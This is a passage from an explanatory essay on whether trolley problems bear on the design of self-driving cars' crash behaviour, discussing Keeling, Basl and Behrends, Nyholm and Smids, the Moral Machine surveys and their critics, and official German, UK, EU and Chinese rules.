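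An emergency stop is a less convincing answer when the danger comes from another vehicle. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a heavy truck that suddenly leaves its lane and heads towards a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can swerve onto the pavement, where it will hit an elderly pedestrian, or it can take the impact, which will kill the five. If it only stops, the truck will still be heading towards it. Even where Davnall is right, somebody has to decide beforehand that the car will only brake. That decision is easy to make and doesn't require anyone to explain the footbridge case.

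Crash records can show how often cars face a real choice. But Keeling thinks that trolley cases would be relevant even if cars never faced one. To get from "this will never happen" to "this is irrelevant", a critic has to assume that only cases cars will actually meet can bear on their design. Keeling rejects this assumption by comparing trolley cases with the ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas (R is a constant). The law describes particles that take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law still describes fairly accurately how many real gases behave. In the same way, a trolley case leaves out most of the detail of real life to show how one property of an action affects whether the action is permissible.

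Keeling gives an example of what this can achieve. The psychologist Julian De Freitas and two colleagues had argued that both people and computers should make avoiding harm their main aim when driving, and that trolley dilemmas would not help cars to do it. Keeling agrees that trolley cases won't make a car better at avoiding harm, but says that isn't their purpose. We can use them to test whether harm is the only thing that matters. If it were, the surgeon in Thomson's example would have to cut up the healthy visitor. Most people are sure this would be wrong, so something besides the amount of harm must matter too.

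The comparison with gases is weak because physicists can measure a real gas to find out where the ideal law breaks down, but nobody can measure whether a principle that fits trolley cases also holds on a road. People can only consult more of their moral judgements, including some of the kind that Königs distrusts. Keeling holds that a consideration that matters in idealised cases should also count on the road unless there is a good reason to think otherwise. This is reasonable for broad considerations, such as whether the car kills someone or fails to save them, but less so for fine distinctions that people have tested only in trolley cases.

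### Keeling's concession and his reply

In discussing the difference between top-down and bottom-up design, Keeling begins by conceding that some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the actions the car may perform. In Leben's maximin proposal, for example, the car estimates each person's chance of survival under each action, then picks the action for which the lowest of those chances is highest. If swerving left would give the people involved survival chances of 90, 90 and 20 percent, and swerving right would give them 50, 50 and 40 percent, the car would go right, because the lowest chance there is 40 percent rather than 20.

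Keeling thinks cars can't make decisions this way, for two reasons. A car may not even know how many people are involved in a crash, so there is no reason to expect it to know their chances of survival. The algorithm also needs top-down design, which he agrees doesn't match engineering practice. He calls the objection "decisive" against this use of trolley cases. That may concede too much, because some planners search for the path that scores best under a written formula, and engineers could add a version of maximin to that formula and give it rough estimates. But a planner that is a single trained network has nowhere to insert the algorithm.

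Keeling's reply depends on a distinction from discussions of utilitarianism between a decision procedure, which is a method for working out what to do, and a criterion of rightness, which is an account of what makes actions right or wrong. A utilitarian can believe that the right action is the one with the best consequences and still advise people not to calculate consequences constantly, because people who act out of gratitude or kindness may do more good. The theory still explains why their actions are right, even though they don't use it to decide what to do.

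Keeling thinks philosophers who design crash algorithms should look for a criterion of rightness that people would use while designing the car, instead of trying to give the car a decision procedure. He recommends value-sensitive design, in which engineers, philosophers and others affected by a product work together to identify the ethical implications of its technical decisions. A team that concluded that killing is worse than letting die could consider this when setting the penalties in a reward formula or choosing training examples.

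Keeling thinks such a team might consider, for example, Frances Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm. Roughly, it allows an action that kills one person if the death results from the same event that saves the greater number, but forbids it if the death is only a means of saving them. Like the means rule, it permits turning the trolley and forbids pushing the heavy man. Keeling doesn't defend this principle, but thinks it fits people's judgements about a wide range of cases better than most others.

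Applying Kamm's principle to cars would take more work. Basl and Behrends suggest a road version of the footbridge case, in which an empty self-driving car is out of control and will hit five pedestrians unless a second one, carrying one passenger, drives into it. In the footbridge case the heavy man's body stops the trolley, but the second car would stop the first just as well with nobody in it, so it is unclear whether the passenger's death would be a means of saving the pedestrians or a side effect. A design team that adopted the principle would have to settle this before it could label the case.

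A criterion of rightness is also useful after training. Two networks can behave identically in ordinary traffic and differently in a rare crash, just as the numbers rule and the means rule agreed about the switch but disagreed about the footbridge. Engineers who know which properties should matter can build pairs of simulated crashes that differ in just one of them and check whether the car's behaviour changes. They can use trolley cases in this way to inspect a learned policy, however the car acquired it.

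### Risk and missing information

Nyholm and Smids also point out that the outcomes in a trolley case are certain, whereas a car has to deal with risks, which they think requires a different kind of reasoning. In their example, a car must either collide with a truck, which could kill its five passengers, or swerve and risk killing a pedestrian. The car does not know how heavy the truck's load is or whether the truck driver will brake at the last moment. It has incomplete information about how slippery the road is and whether its passengers are wearing seat belts. The pedestrian might also jump out of the way. Nyholm and Smids suspect that many people who would refuse to hit the pedestrian if he were certain to die would accept a 1 percent chance of killing him to save the five.

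Keeling answers with the standard model of decision-making under uncertainty, which calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying the moral value, or utility, of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. He defines outcomes broadly enough to include how a death came about, so that killing someone can count as worse than letting them die. Trolley cases help only with the utilities. Each action in a trolley case has one certain outcome, so its expected utility is just the utility of that outcome. Trolley cases are therefore a poor model of the uncertainty a car faces, but a convenient way to compare the values of outcomes without also considering probabilities.

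Invented numbers for the truck example show how the two parts interact. Suppose each of the five passengers has a 40 percent chance of dying if the car stays in the truck's path and no chance if it swerves. The pedestrian has a 50 percent chance of dying if the car swerves and is otherwise safe. A death that the car fails to prevent counts as −1, and a death that it causes counts as −*w*. Staying then scores −5 × 0.4 = −2, and swerving scores −0.5*w*, so the car swerves if *w* is less than 4 and stays if *w* is greater.

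Suppose that better sensors show that the pedestrian has seen the car and is ready to jump, so his chance of dying is only 10 percent. Swerving scores −0.1*w*, or −0.6 if *w* is 6, and the car swerves after all. The better information changes what the car does, but it is no reason to change *w*. This is why Keeling thinks it is pointless to discuss expected utility before settling what utility is.

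His reply shows that trolley cases are still relevant when there is risk, but not that they are enough. The formula works only if a designer can express a moral consideration as a number and multiply it by a probability. Some people believe that killing an innocent person is always forbidden. If the designer represents this as a value of minus infinity, any action with the slightest chance of killing someone becomes infinitely bad, and since every journey carries some chance, the car can never drive anywhere. If the designer uses a finite number instead, a 1 percent chance of killing someone automatically counts as a hundredth as bad as killing them. That may be right, but trolley cases can't confirm it, because every outcome in them is certain.

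Basl and Behrends point to an easy remedy, which is to add the risk to the case. A philosopher can ask about a switch that has only an 80 percent chance of diverting the trolley, or specify who will be legally liable for the deaths. Researchers could ask the public such questions too. The classic cases leave out these details only for simplicity.

Trolley cases usually leave out fault as well. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that both Kamm and the philosopher Antti Kauppinen regard this as a serious difference. The people on the tracks are all equally innocent, but someone whose reckless driving causes an emergency should perhaps bear more of the risk. Carmakers may also owe special duties to their passengers. Keeling accepts that trolley cases can't provide the whole answer for this reason, but rightly replies that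 one consideration doesn't stop mattering because others matter too. Still, a design team that relied only on the trolley literature would find very little guidance on how much fault should count.

### What to put in the training set

Basl and Behrends think both sides have misunderstood how trolley cases relate to cars. Those they call "trolley optimists" would reach a verdict on a trolley case and then make the car behave the same way in a similar crash. But how a learning car behaves in any one crash depends on all of its training, and its developers can't set its response to one situation without affecting its responses to others. The developers' ethical choice is therefore about the training as a whole, including how much of the training data should consist of crashes.

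They imagine two programmers on the same team arguing about this. The first wants to leave situations where harm is unavoidable out of the training, because the car will very rarely be in one and should train for the situations it is likely to meet. The second replies that even if they are rare, it is extremely important that the car does the right thing in them. The first answers that if too much of the training is about crashes, the car may become less safe in normal driving and could even crash more often.

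Both programmers might accept the principle that one should save as many lives as possible, and a trolley case might have convinced them of it. It still doesn't follow that they should train the car to hit one person instead of five. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year die in ordinary driving, and that better choices in dilemmas would save another 20. Training on dilemmas might make the car slightly worse at everything else:

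| Effect on ordinary driving | Extra deaths in ordinary driving | Lives saved in dilemmas | Change in total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 fewer |
| 1 percent more deaths | 10 | 20 | 10 fewer |
| 2 percent more deaths | 20 | 20 | No change |
| 3 percent more deaths | 30 | 20 | 10 more |

If training on dilemmas worsens ordinary driving by more than 2 percent, it causes more deaths than it prevents. If the training achieved only half of the possible improvement in dilemmas, the limit would be 1 percent. Beyond the limit, programmers who want to save the most lives should leave dilemmas out of the training, even if the car then sometimes hits five people when it could have hit one. They would regret those deaths, but they would still be following the principle they learned from the trolley case.

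This is a strong argument against copying verdicts into cars, but its practical importance depends on how much crash training worsens ordinary driving. Basl and Behrends say only that it could, and give no measurements. The effect might be large in a small network that learns everything from one set of examples, but close to zero in a car whose planner uses a written formula, because changing a number that matters only in emergencies need not weaken the rest of the training. If there is no effect, the first row of the table applies, and leaving out dilemmas results in 20 more deaths a year.

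The answer also depends on what the programmers value. Suppose they believe a death in a dilemma is especially bad because the car has in effect selected its victim, so they count each of the 20 deaths as three. Training on dilemmas is then worthwhile only if it worsens ordinary driving by less than 6 percent. Another team might count all deaths equally and keep the limit at 2 percent. The programmers therefore need a moral view even to decide against training on dilemmas.

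Two years later, in the longer *Trolleys and Autonomous Vehicles*, Behrends and Basl (2022) extend the argument to any technology that uses machine learning. They say that writing on cars and trolleys has been mistaken about how engineers are likely to build the cars, and that this is why trolley cases are "not immediately useful" in answering moral questions about them. The word "immediately" matters because a trolley case can still support a principle, which can then guide the training. But a verdict on the case doesn't show what the training should contain.

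### Who decides, and when

Nyholm and Smids argue that people make the most morally important decisions about a driverless car well in advance, when they plan how it will respond. The car only carries out those decisions, so they consider it misleading to say, as discussions often do, that the car makes a life-or-death decision in a split second. Designers are therefore in a very different position from the bystander at the switch, who has to act alone and at once.

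The designers have time, and they don't work alone. Nyholm and Smids list ordinary citizens, lawyers, ethicists, engineers, risk experts and manufacturers among those who should take part. They have different interests and need to negotiate a solution they can all accept. They can consider anything they think relevant, whereas the bystander in a thought experiment knows only how many people are on each track. They can also revise the software if it turns out badly.

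Planning ahead may even change which principle is appropriate. Nyholm and Smids suggest that minimising expected deaths could be easier to justify as a policy for designing cars than as a standard for judging what a driver did in an emergency. People can sympathise with a driver who froze, but a design team cannot offer the same excuse because it makes its decisions in advance.

Nyholm and Smids hold that a car with no definite response prepared for crash dilemmas is not ready for real traffic, and that failing to prepare one means giving up a responsibility to control what happens on the roads. This conflicts with Basl and Behrends's conclusion that a conscientious designer might train on no dilemmas. Nyholm and Smids are right that designers have a duty to think about these crashes, because the car will do something in them whether or not anyone has planned it. But if designers have compared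 the options and found that preparing for dilemmas would lead to more deaths overall, leaving them out is a responsible decision. Designers can't justify leaving them out without first making that comparison.

If nobody makes the decision openly, commercial pressure may determine it. Gurney imagines two manufacturers, one whose cars would sacrifice their occupants to save others and one whose cars would not, and expects most customers to buy from the second. Legal liability may also influence the decision. Suppose a driver is about to hit five pedestrians, and the car could take over and swerve into one. Gurney argues that the manufacturer would not be liable for the five deaths if the car left the driver in control, but could be liable for the one if the car intervened. This gives the company a strong incentive to design cars not to intervene, which amounts to treating killing as far worse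 than letting die.

Such a choice can be controversial. Nyholm recounts how Christoph von Hugo, a Mercedes representative, said at the 2016 Paris motor show that the company's self-driving cars would always put the people inside them first. After a public outcry, he said that his remarks had been taken out of context, and the company maintained that it had not decided.

Himmelreich concludes from people's deep disagreements that society should treat the whole matter as a political problem. Keeling denies that public acceptance is enough, and also doubts that moral arguments prevent it, since the public accepts laws against theft and murder that are justified partly on moral grounds. That example is less reassuring than it seems, because almost everybody already agrees that murder is wrong. Where people disagree, such as over whether a car should protect its passengers first, they may well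 need a political compromise, but the people negotiating it will still want to know which considerations are worth defending.

### Priorities instead of verdicts

The objection to leaving everything to machine learning has two versions. The first is that designers must decide in advance whom the car should hit in each kind of crash. Himmelreich, Roff, and Basl and Behrends argue convincingly against this version. A single trained network has no place to store a list of these decisions, the car won't know the facts they depend on, and training it to match them might kill more people than it saves.

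The objection can also mean that designers must decide what the car should give weight to and how much. None of these critics argues against this, and most insist on it. Roff wants engineers to be open about the objectives they give their cars and how they trade them off. Basl and Behrends want designers to put together the training set with their values in mind. The reward formula and training data give a learning car priorities whether or not anyone chose them deliberately.

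The skidding motorcyclist shows how this can happen by accident. Suppose developers give the car points for progress and a large penalty for any collision it is involved in. If the car brakes, the motorcycle hits the crowd, but the car hits no one and incurs no penalty. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it incurs the penalty. It will therefore brake whether there are five people in the crowd or fifty. The developers may never have thought about the difference between killing and letting die, but their formula gives no weight to deaths the car fails to prevent. Even people who think killing is much worse than letting die might reject that when there are fifty people in the crowd.

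Settling priorities takes much less than a full solution to the trolley problem. In the truck example with the original numbers, the car swerves for any value of *w* below 4. People who would set *w* at 1, 2 or 3 have different moral views but can all approve of the same car. Developers can vary the risk weights in their software, see where its behaviour changes, and concentrate on the disagreements that affect it. This would also help with Himmelreich's political problem, because people can agree on a range of weights more easily than on a theory.

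Recent writing has moved towards this more modest position. According to the publisher's description of *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, the 2022 collection that includes Behrends and Basl's chapter, very few philosophers now accept the trolley problem as a perfect analogy for driverless cars. Nyholm, who had criticised the comparison in 2016, argued in 2023 that it is bound to be useful at least indirectly, because explaining where it fails helps to identify what matters on real roads. One could say the same of many bad comparisons. Nyholm's better reason for keeping it is that some distinctions in the trolley literature apply directly to traffic. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White, for example, find ways in the early papers by Foot and Thomson to distinguish people already involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not.

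A design team could apply that distinction by giving extra weight to the safety of someone on the pavement whom the emergency would not otherwise affect. It would still have to decide how much. If a weight of 3 makes the car swerve towards the pedestrian and a weight of 6 makes it stay in the truck's path, the team needs a reason to choose one weight over the other, and more driving data won't provide it.

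## What the public and the law say a car should do

Public opinion or the law might supply that reason. If most people agreed about whom a car should protect, developers could use their answers as labels or set the car's risk weights to match. Developers would only have to comply if legislators had already decided. Researchers have surveyed the public about this since 2015, and the first official rules appeared in 2017. The survey results match the rules on some points and conflict with them on others, including whether a car may favour children.

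### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of 1,928 US residents in total. In the first, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Average approval of the sacrifice was 23 percent when it would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number saved. In the third, participants imagined a family member beside them in the car. They approved less, but their average rating was still above the middle of the scale.

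Participants approved of such cars more than they wanted to buy them. In the third survey, they rated their likelihood of buying a car on a scale from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the participant and a relative to save more people. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several kinds of software. Software that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for how moral it was and 50 for how much participants wanted other people's cars to have it, but only 33 for how much they wanted to buy it themselves.

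Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each person gains by not cooperating. Governments often solve such problems through regulation, such as requiring children to be vaccinated before starting school. But most participants disapproved of a law that would make cars sacrifice passengers, and the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

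The law could therefore cause more deaths by delaying safer cars. Suppose that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, that self-driving cars would cut this to 100, and that a law on sacrificing passengers would prevent another 10 deaths a year. If the law delayed the changeover by one year, 900 more people would die, and it would take the law 90 years to prevent that many deaths.

These are early opinions about a product that nobody in the survey could buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that they may not last. Robotaxis also make the question about buying less relevant, because a passenger who hails one doesn't choose its software. The surveys still show a problem with training a car on public opinion. Labels based on what people find moral would teach the car to sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, but labels based on what the same people would buy would teach it to protect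 the passenger.

### The Moral Machine

The MIT game, called the Moral Machine, went online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by players in 233 countries, dependencies and territories. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the player chooses whether it stays on course or swerves. Either choice kills between one and five characters and spares the others. The 20 types of character include a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

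The game tested nine factors. Each session had 13 scenarios, two on each of six contrasts: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The remaining scenario was completely random. The software varied the other three factors at random: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

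Awad and colleagues measured the influence of each factor by its average marginal component effect. For age, this is

average over all other features of [P(spared | young) − P(spared | old)]

where P(spared | young) is the probability that players spare a group of young characters. Invented numbers show how it works. Suppose players spare a young group 80 percent of the time if the car only has to stay on course to miss it, and 70 percent of the time if the car has to swerve. For an old group, the figures are 30 and 20 percent. The difference between young and old is 50 percentage points in either position, so the effect of age is 0.5. The same four figures give the effect of staying on course. Players spare 55 percent of the groups that the car would miss by staying, and 45 percent of those it would miss by swerving, so that effect is 0.1. The two effects can be separated because the software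 assigned the positions at random.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Awad and colleagues explain in a supplement that scenarios about age always set a younger group against an older one, so the age effect of 0.49 means players spared the younger group about 75 percent of the time and the older group about 25 percent. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, or roughly 53 percent to 47. Players also favoured people who crossed legally and people of high status. They had weaker preferences for the fit over the unfit, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers.

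These effect sizes depend partly on the design of the game. According to an estimate in the supplement, if half of the scenarios about age had offered a choice between groups of similar age, the effect of age would have been about half as large, and the effects of staying on course and of crossing legally would have been larger. A developer therefore can't use the effect sizes directly as risk weights. An effect of 0.49 for age doesn't mean that a child's life counts for 49 percent more than an old person's.

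An average also hides how opinion is distributed. If half of the players always spared the young and the other half ignored age, the effect would be 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if every player spared the young three times out of four. Half of the public wants cars to ignore age in the first case, and nobody does in the second.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 players, grouped them statistically by how similar their results were on all nine factors, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France, and some countries and territories that France has influenced.

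The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Players in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong one for women over men. Players cared more about sparing the greater number in more individualistic countries, and favoured high-status characters more in countries with high inequality. Those in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of people who crossed illegally, presumably because more people there break the rules and fewer are punished for it.

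The clusters differ mostly in the strength of their preferences, and Awad and colleagues take the broad agreement as a sign that common principles for machines are possible. That is reasonable for drafting general principles but less helpful for writing software, because a planner has to weight each consideration, and the countries differ on the weights. A company that sold the same car in Tokyo and Bogotá would have to choose one city's preferences over the other's or write two versions. There is also reason to doubt that the right way to treat an elderly pedestrian depends on the country.

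### Criticisms of the game

Many people have objected that the players were self-selected. Awad and colleagues accept this and say the players probably resemble the internet-connected, technology-minded people who will use self-driving cars first. They advise policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive, but defend them by noting that the clusters match cultural groupings other researchers had already found.

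Two of their critics, Bigman and Gray (2020), provide better evidence in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They gave a simpler version of the same choices to samples that roughly represented the US and British populations, and the results closely matched the game's worldwide results. Self-selection therefore doesn't seem to explain the preferences, at least in those two countries.

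Bigman and Gray objected that the game forced players to treat people unequally. Someone who thought a car should ignore gender still had to pick either the men or the women. So they gave 1,223 of their participants a third option, treating both groups equally. Among those who had to choose, 87.7 percent would save women rather than men, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9 percent preferred it. About 80 percent wanted the lives of children and elderly people treated equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer on every question except the one about the number of lives.

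In a reply published alongside the criticism, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third more attractive. They suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe it just as accurately. Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7 percent to ignore status. The main exception was crossing the road illegally, where 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

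The reply also included new data from sliders that players could move after a session to show how much each factor should matter. The middle of the scale meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 players, this was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, but most players still wanted to favour the young. Awad and colleagues concede that the game's result on status probably reflected a bias that players would be unhappy to see in a real car.

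The sliders are not a neutral test either, because players saw them just after spending 13 rounds deciding whom to kill. Each slider also started at an estimate of the player's preference based on those choices, so anyone who wanted equality had to move it to the middle.

A calculation helps to reconcile the two sets of results on age. Players who ignore age spare young and old groups equally often, so they add nothing to the effect. If 80 percent of players had ignored age, the effect could have been at most 0.2. It was 0.49, so at least 49 percent of the choices must have depended on age, even though players could have based them on something else, such as which group was crossing legally. Either the players differed from Bigman and Gray's participants, or many people use age when they have to pick a victim but would rather cars did not. The second explanation seems more likely, because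 Bigman and Gray's participants also favoured the young when they had no third option.

The outcomes in the game are also certain. The car identifies children and doctors without error, and everyone it hits dies. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Keeling's defence of simple cases applies here, since people's choices can still show what they value when the outcomes are certain. But the game can't show whether people would accept a 5 percent risk to a child to avoid a 10 percent risk to an adult, which is closer to the choice a planner makes.

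### Turning votes into rules

*Machine Ethics* summarises several other critics, who object to deciding ethical questions by vote at all. Etienne opposes both using the game's results to decide what cars should do and settling such matters by voting. Abby Everett Jaques called the game a monster in the title of her critique. *Machine Ethics* itself argues that ethics begins with critical thinking, and that parents would be outraged if a school taught children to imitate the majority.

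Awad and colleagues can answer part of this criticism, because they say that public preferences should not necessarily be the main authority on policy. They measured opinion because people won't buy or tolerate cars whose behaviour appals them. The criticism applies more to developers who use the answers as training targets. Researchers have since trained small models on the game's data and compared language models' responses with it.

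Voting also has a technical difficulty, which appears as soon as a car has more than two options. Suppose a car can hit a wall and injure its passenger, hit a cyclist, or hit a pedestrian who is crossing on a red light. Three equally large groups of voters rank the options differently:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to protect people outside the car, above all pedestrians | Wall | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
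| Want to protect the passenger, then pedestrians | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Wall |
| Blame the pedestrian and want to protect the cyclist | Pedestrian | Wall | Cyclist |

Two thirds of the voters would rather the car hit the wall than the cyclist, two thirds would rather it hit the cyclist than the pedestrian, and two thirds would rather it hit the pedestrian than the wall. Whatever the car does, most voters prefer something else. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. Developers can avoid it by giving each option an average score, but different scoring methods can produce different winners, and a vote on the crash doesn't determine which method to use.

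### Choices behind a virtual wheel

People might behave differently in a car from how they answer a questionnaire. Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University in Germany tested this in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017). They gave 105 people virtual-reality headsets and put them in the driver's seat of a virtual car on a suburban road. Obstacles appeared out of the fog in both lanes, or sometimes in only one, and the driver had to choose a lane. The 17 kinds of obstacle included inanimate objects, animals, people and groups. Drivers had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

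Sütfeld and colleagues then tested whether simple models could predict the choices. Their main model gave each obstacle a single number, its value of life. Leaving out small corrections for the driver's lane, the probability of choosing the left lane was

1 / (1 + e^−(R − L))

where L and R are the values of the obstacles on the left and right. If the two are equal, the probability is 50 percent. The model gave a boy a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, so it predicted that drivers would save the boy in 65.5 percent of direct comparisons. When Sütfeld and colleagues tested it on choices that they had not used to fit it, it predicted 91.6 percent correctly with four seconds to decide and 80.8 percent with one second.

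This result is weaker support for giving a car a short list of values than it appears, because many of the choices were easy. Almost anyone would hit an inanimate object to save a child, and a model gets credit for predicting each such case. An even simpler model, which treated all single humans as equal and all animals as equal, did almost as well in the four-second trials, at 91.2 percent. The figure of 91.6 percent is therefore a poor measure of how well one number per person captures hard choices between people. Sütfeld and colleagues had also excluded three drivers who went against the model's predictions in more than half of their trials, which would have raised its score a little.

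The time limit produced a clearer result. When one lane was empty, drivers still hit the obstacle in 2.8 percent of the slow trials and 12 percent of the fast ones, presumably by mistake. Sütfeld and colleagues see this as a reason to let software decide. The result also suggests that developers shouldn't train a car to copy what people do in the last second before a crash, because some of those actions are mistakes.

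In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) used a similar set-up to study numbers, age and self-sacrifice. They analysed the choices of 189 people, who had four seconds to make each one. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six adults stood in the other, between 94 and 96 percent of drivers hit the one. Drivers usually spared children over adults, and adults over the elderly.

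In some trials, with a single adult on the pavement and a group on the road, most drivers drove onto the pavement to save the group, and did so more consistently once it had three or more people. Faulhaber and colleagues had expected drivers to protect the person on the pavement, who was not taking part in traffic. In another set of trials, drivers could avoid a group only by going over a cliff. In the best-fitting model, drivers switched to sacrificing themselves when the group grew from four people to five.

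That willingness to die contrasts with the reluctance to buy a self-sacrificing car, but the participants risked nothing by driving off a virtual cliff. The virtual car travelled at only 36 km/h, and some participants said afterwards that they had thought this too slow to kill anyone. They may have hit small groups expecting to injure rather than kill people, and driven off the cliff only to avoid large groups. The participants' average age was 24, and Faulhaber and colleagues suspect that some treated the experiment as a game.

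Virtual reality made little difference to the answers. In *How does the method change what we measure?* (Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues, 2019), participants faced the same kinds of dilemma in realistic scenes and as plain text. Across both forms, they saved children in about 90 percent of cases and the elderly in about 10 percent. In one of the two studies, realistic scenes made people value the elderly more, but age remained the strongest influence. The Moral Machine's cartoon figures therefore don't explain the preference for the young. However, all of these experiments forced a choice, so Bigman and Gray's objection still applies.

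People may also hold a car to a different standard from a human driver. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants judged the same actions when taken by a human driver and by a car. They rated the human's actions as more justified in every case, though they favoured saving more lives whoever was driving. A car that perfectly imitated good drivers might still be blamed more than they are.

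### Official rules

Germany published the first official guidelines on these choices. Its transport minister appointed a commission of legal scholars, scientists, and representatives of industry and the church, led by a former judge of the country's constitutional court. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) sets out 20 rules, three of which deal directly with dilemmas.

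Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. This matches the strongest preference in the Moral Machine. Rule 8 says that a real dilemma, such as a choice between one human life and another, depends too much on the particular situation for anyone to standardise it or program an ethically unquestionable response. Developers should instead design the technology to avoid accidents.

Rule 9 limits what a car may do when an accident is unavoidable. Developers may not program it to distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. They also may not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable. People who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

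The permission to reduce injuries seems to conflict with the ban on offsetting victims. One way to reconcile them is to consider the decision at the time developers make it. Suppose six people will be in a crash, five ahead of the car and one to the side, and nobody knows yet who will be where. Each has a 5 in 6 chance of dying if the car stays on course and a 1 in 6 chance if it swerves. All six would benefit from a policy of swerving, so adopting it does not trade one known person's life for another's. The argument is weaker where people don't share the risks equally. Someone who never travels by car gains little from a policy that protects passengers by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

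In August 2017, the German government adopted a plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving wrote some of them into law. The act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the system may not weigh them by personal characteristics. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, contains a similar ban.

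The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to make Britain's roads safer overall. This standard applies to driving as a whole, so it gives companies a strong reason to prevent crashes but doesn't specify whom a car should protect in one. The comparison with careful drivers doesn't settle that question, because they disagree about such dilemmas and rarely have time to think about them.

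On 23 July 2025, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethical guidelines for developing automated driving, from driver assistance to full automation. Li (2025) reports in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* that when an accident is unavoidable, the system should show a high degree of respect for life and actively look for ways to minimise harm. The guidelines protect people inside and outside the vehicle. Liu reports in *事关驾驶自动化技术!科技部重磅发布*, for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that they also call for fairness, the avoidance of bias, and clear records of developers' algorithms and models that can be checked at any time.

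Minimising harm, though it sounds more definite than Germany's rule 8, leaves open how many serious injuries are as bad as a death and whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Gong Ke, a member of the national ethics subcommittee that drew up the guidelines, told Wang that developers must fully consider the public's values (*Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, 2025). If that meant following the Moral Machine results, it could conflict with the guidelines' principle of fairness.

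### Where the rules and the surveys conflict

How far the German rules clash with public opinion depends on which survey one believes:

| Factor | Moral Machine | Bigman and Gray, with equal treatment allowed | German rules of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Strong preference for saving more | The only factor on which equal treatment was not the most common answer | Reducing injuries may be justifiable |
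| Age | Strong preference for the young | About 80 percent chose equal treatment | No distinction allowed |
| Gender | Weak preference for women | 97.9 percent chose equal treatment | No distinction allowed |
| Fitness | Weak preference for the fit | 88.8 percent wanted cars to ignore it | No distinction allowed |

The conflict over gender and fitness disappears once people can ask for equal treatment, but the conflict over age may not. Awad and colleagues warn that if a government refuses to give children special status, it should expect a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child. This is plausible, since people would see the child's photograph in the news. But a government could also expect a backlash if a car killed a grandmother because its software assigned her life a lower value.

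Legislators didn't have to solve the trolley problem to forbid cars from considering age. They only had to agree that age should not decide who lives, and their reasons could differ. Some might believe that every life has equal worth, while others might distrust companies to rank people. Königs hoped designers would proceed in the same way, starting with general judgements instead of intuitions about single crashes.

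A ban on weighing people by characteristics such as age is hard to apply because it leaves unclear whether estimating how easily they would be hurt counts as weighing them. An old person is more likely than a young adult to die from the same impact. Suppose a car must hit one of two people at the same speed, and that the impact would kill a 30-year-old 10 percent of the time and an 80-year-old 30 percent of the time. Software that minimises expected deaths will hit the 30-year-old. Age decides the outcome even though the software values both lives equally. Developers could treat the two alike by assigning both the average risk of 20 percent, but over many such crashes this would kill more people.

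A learning car can also break the rule without anyone intending it, by copying drivers who give way more readily to some pedestrians than to others. Deleting age from the labels wouldn't be enough, because the car could still infer it from height and walking speed. Developers could check by simulating a child and then an adult in the same position, but they would have to interpret any difference carefully. Children run into the road unexpectedly, so braking earlier near them is sensible, and few people would call it discrimination.

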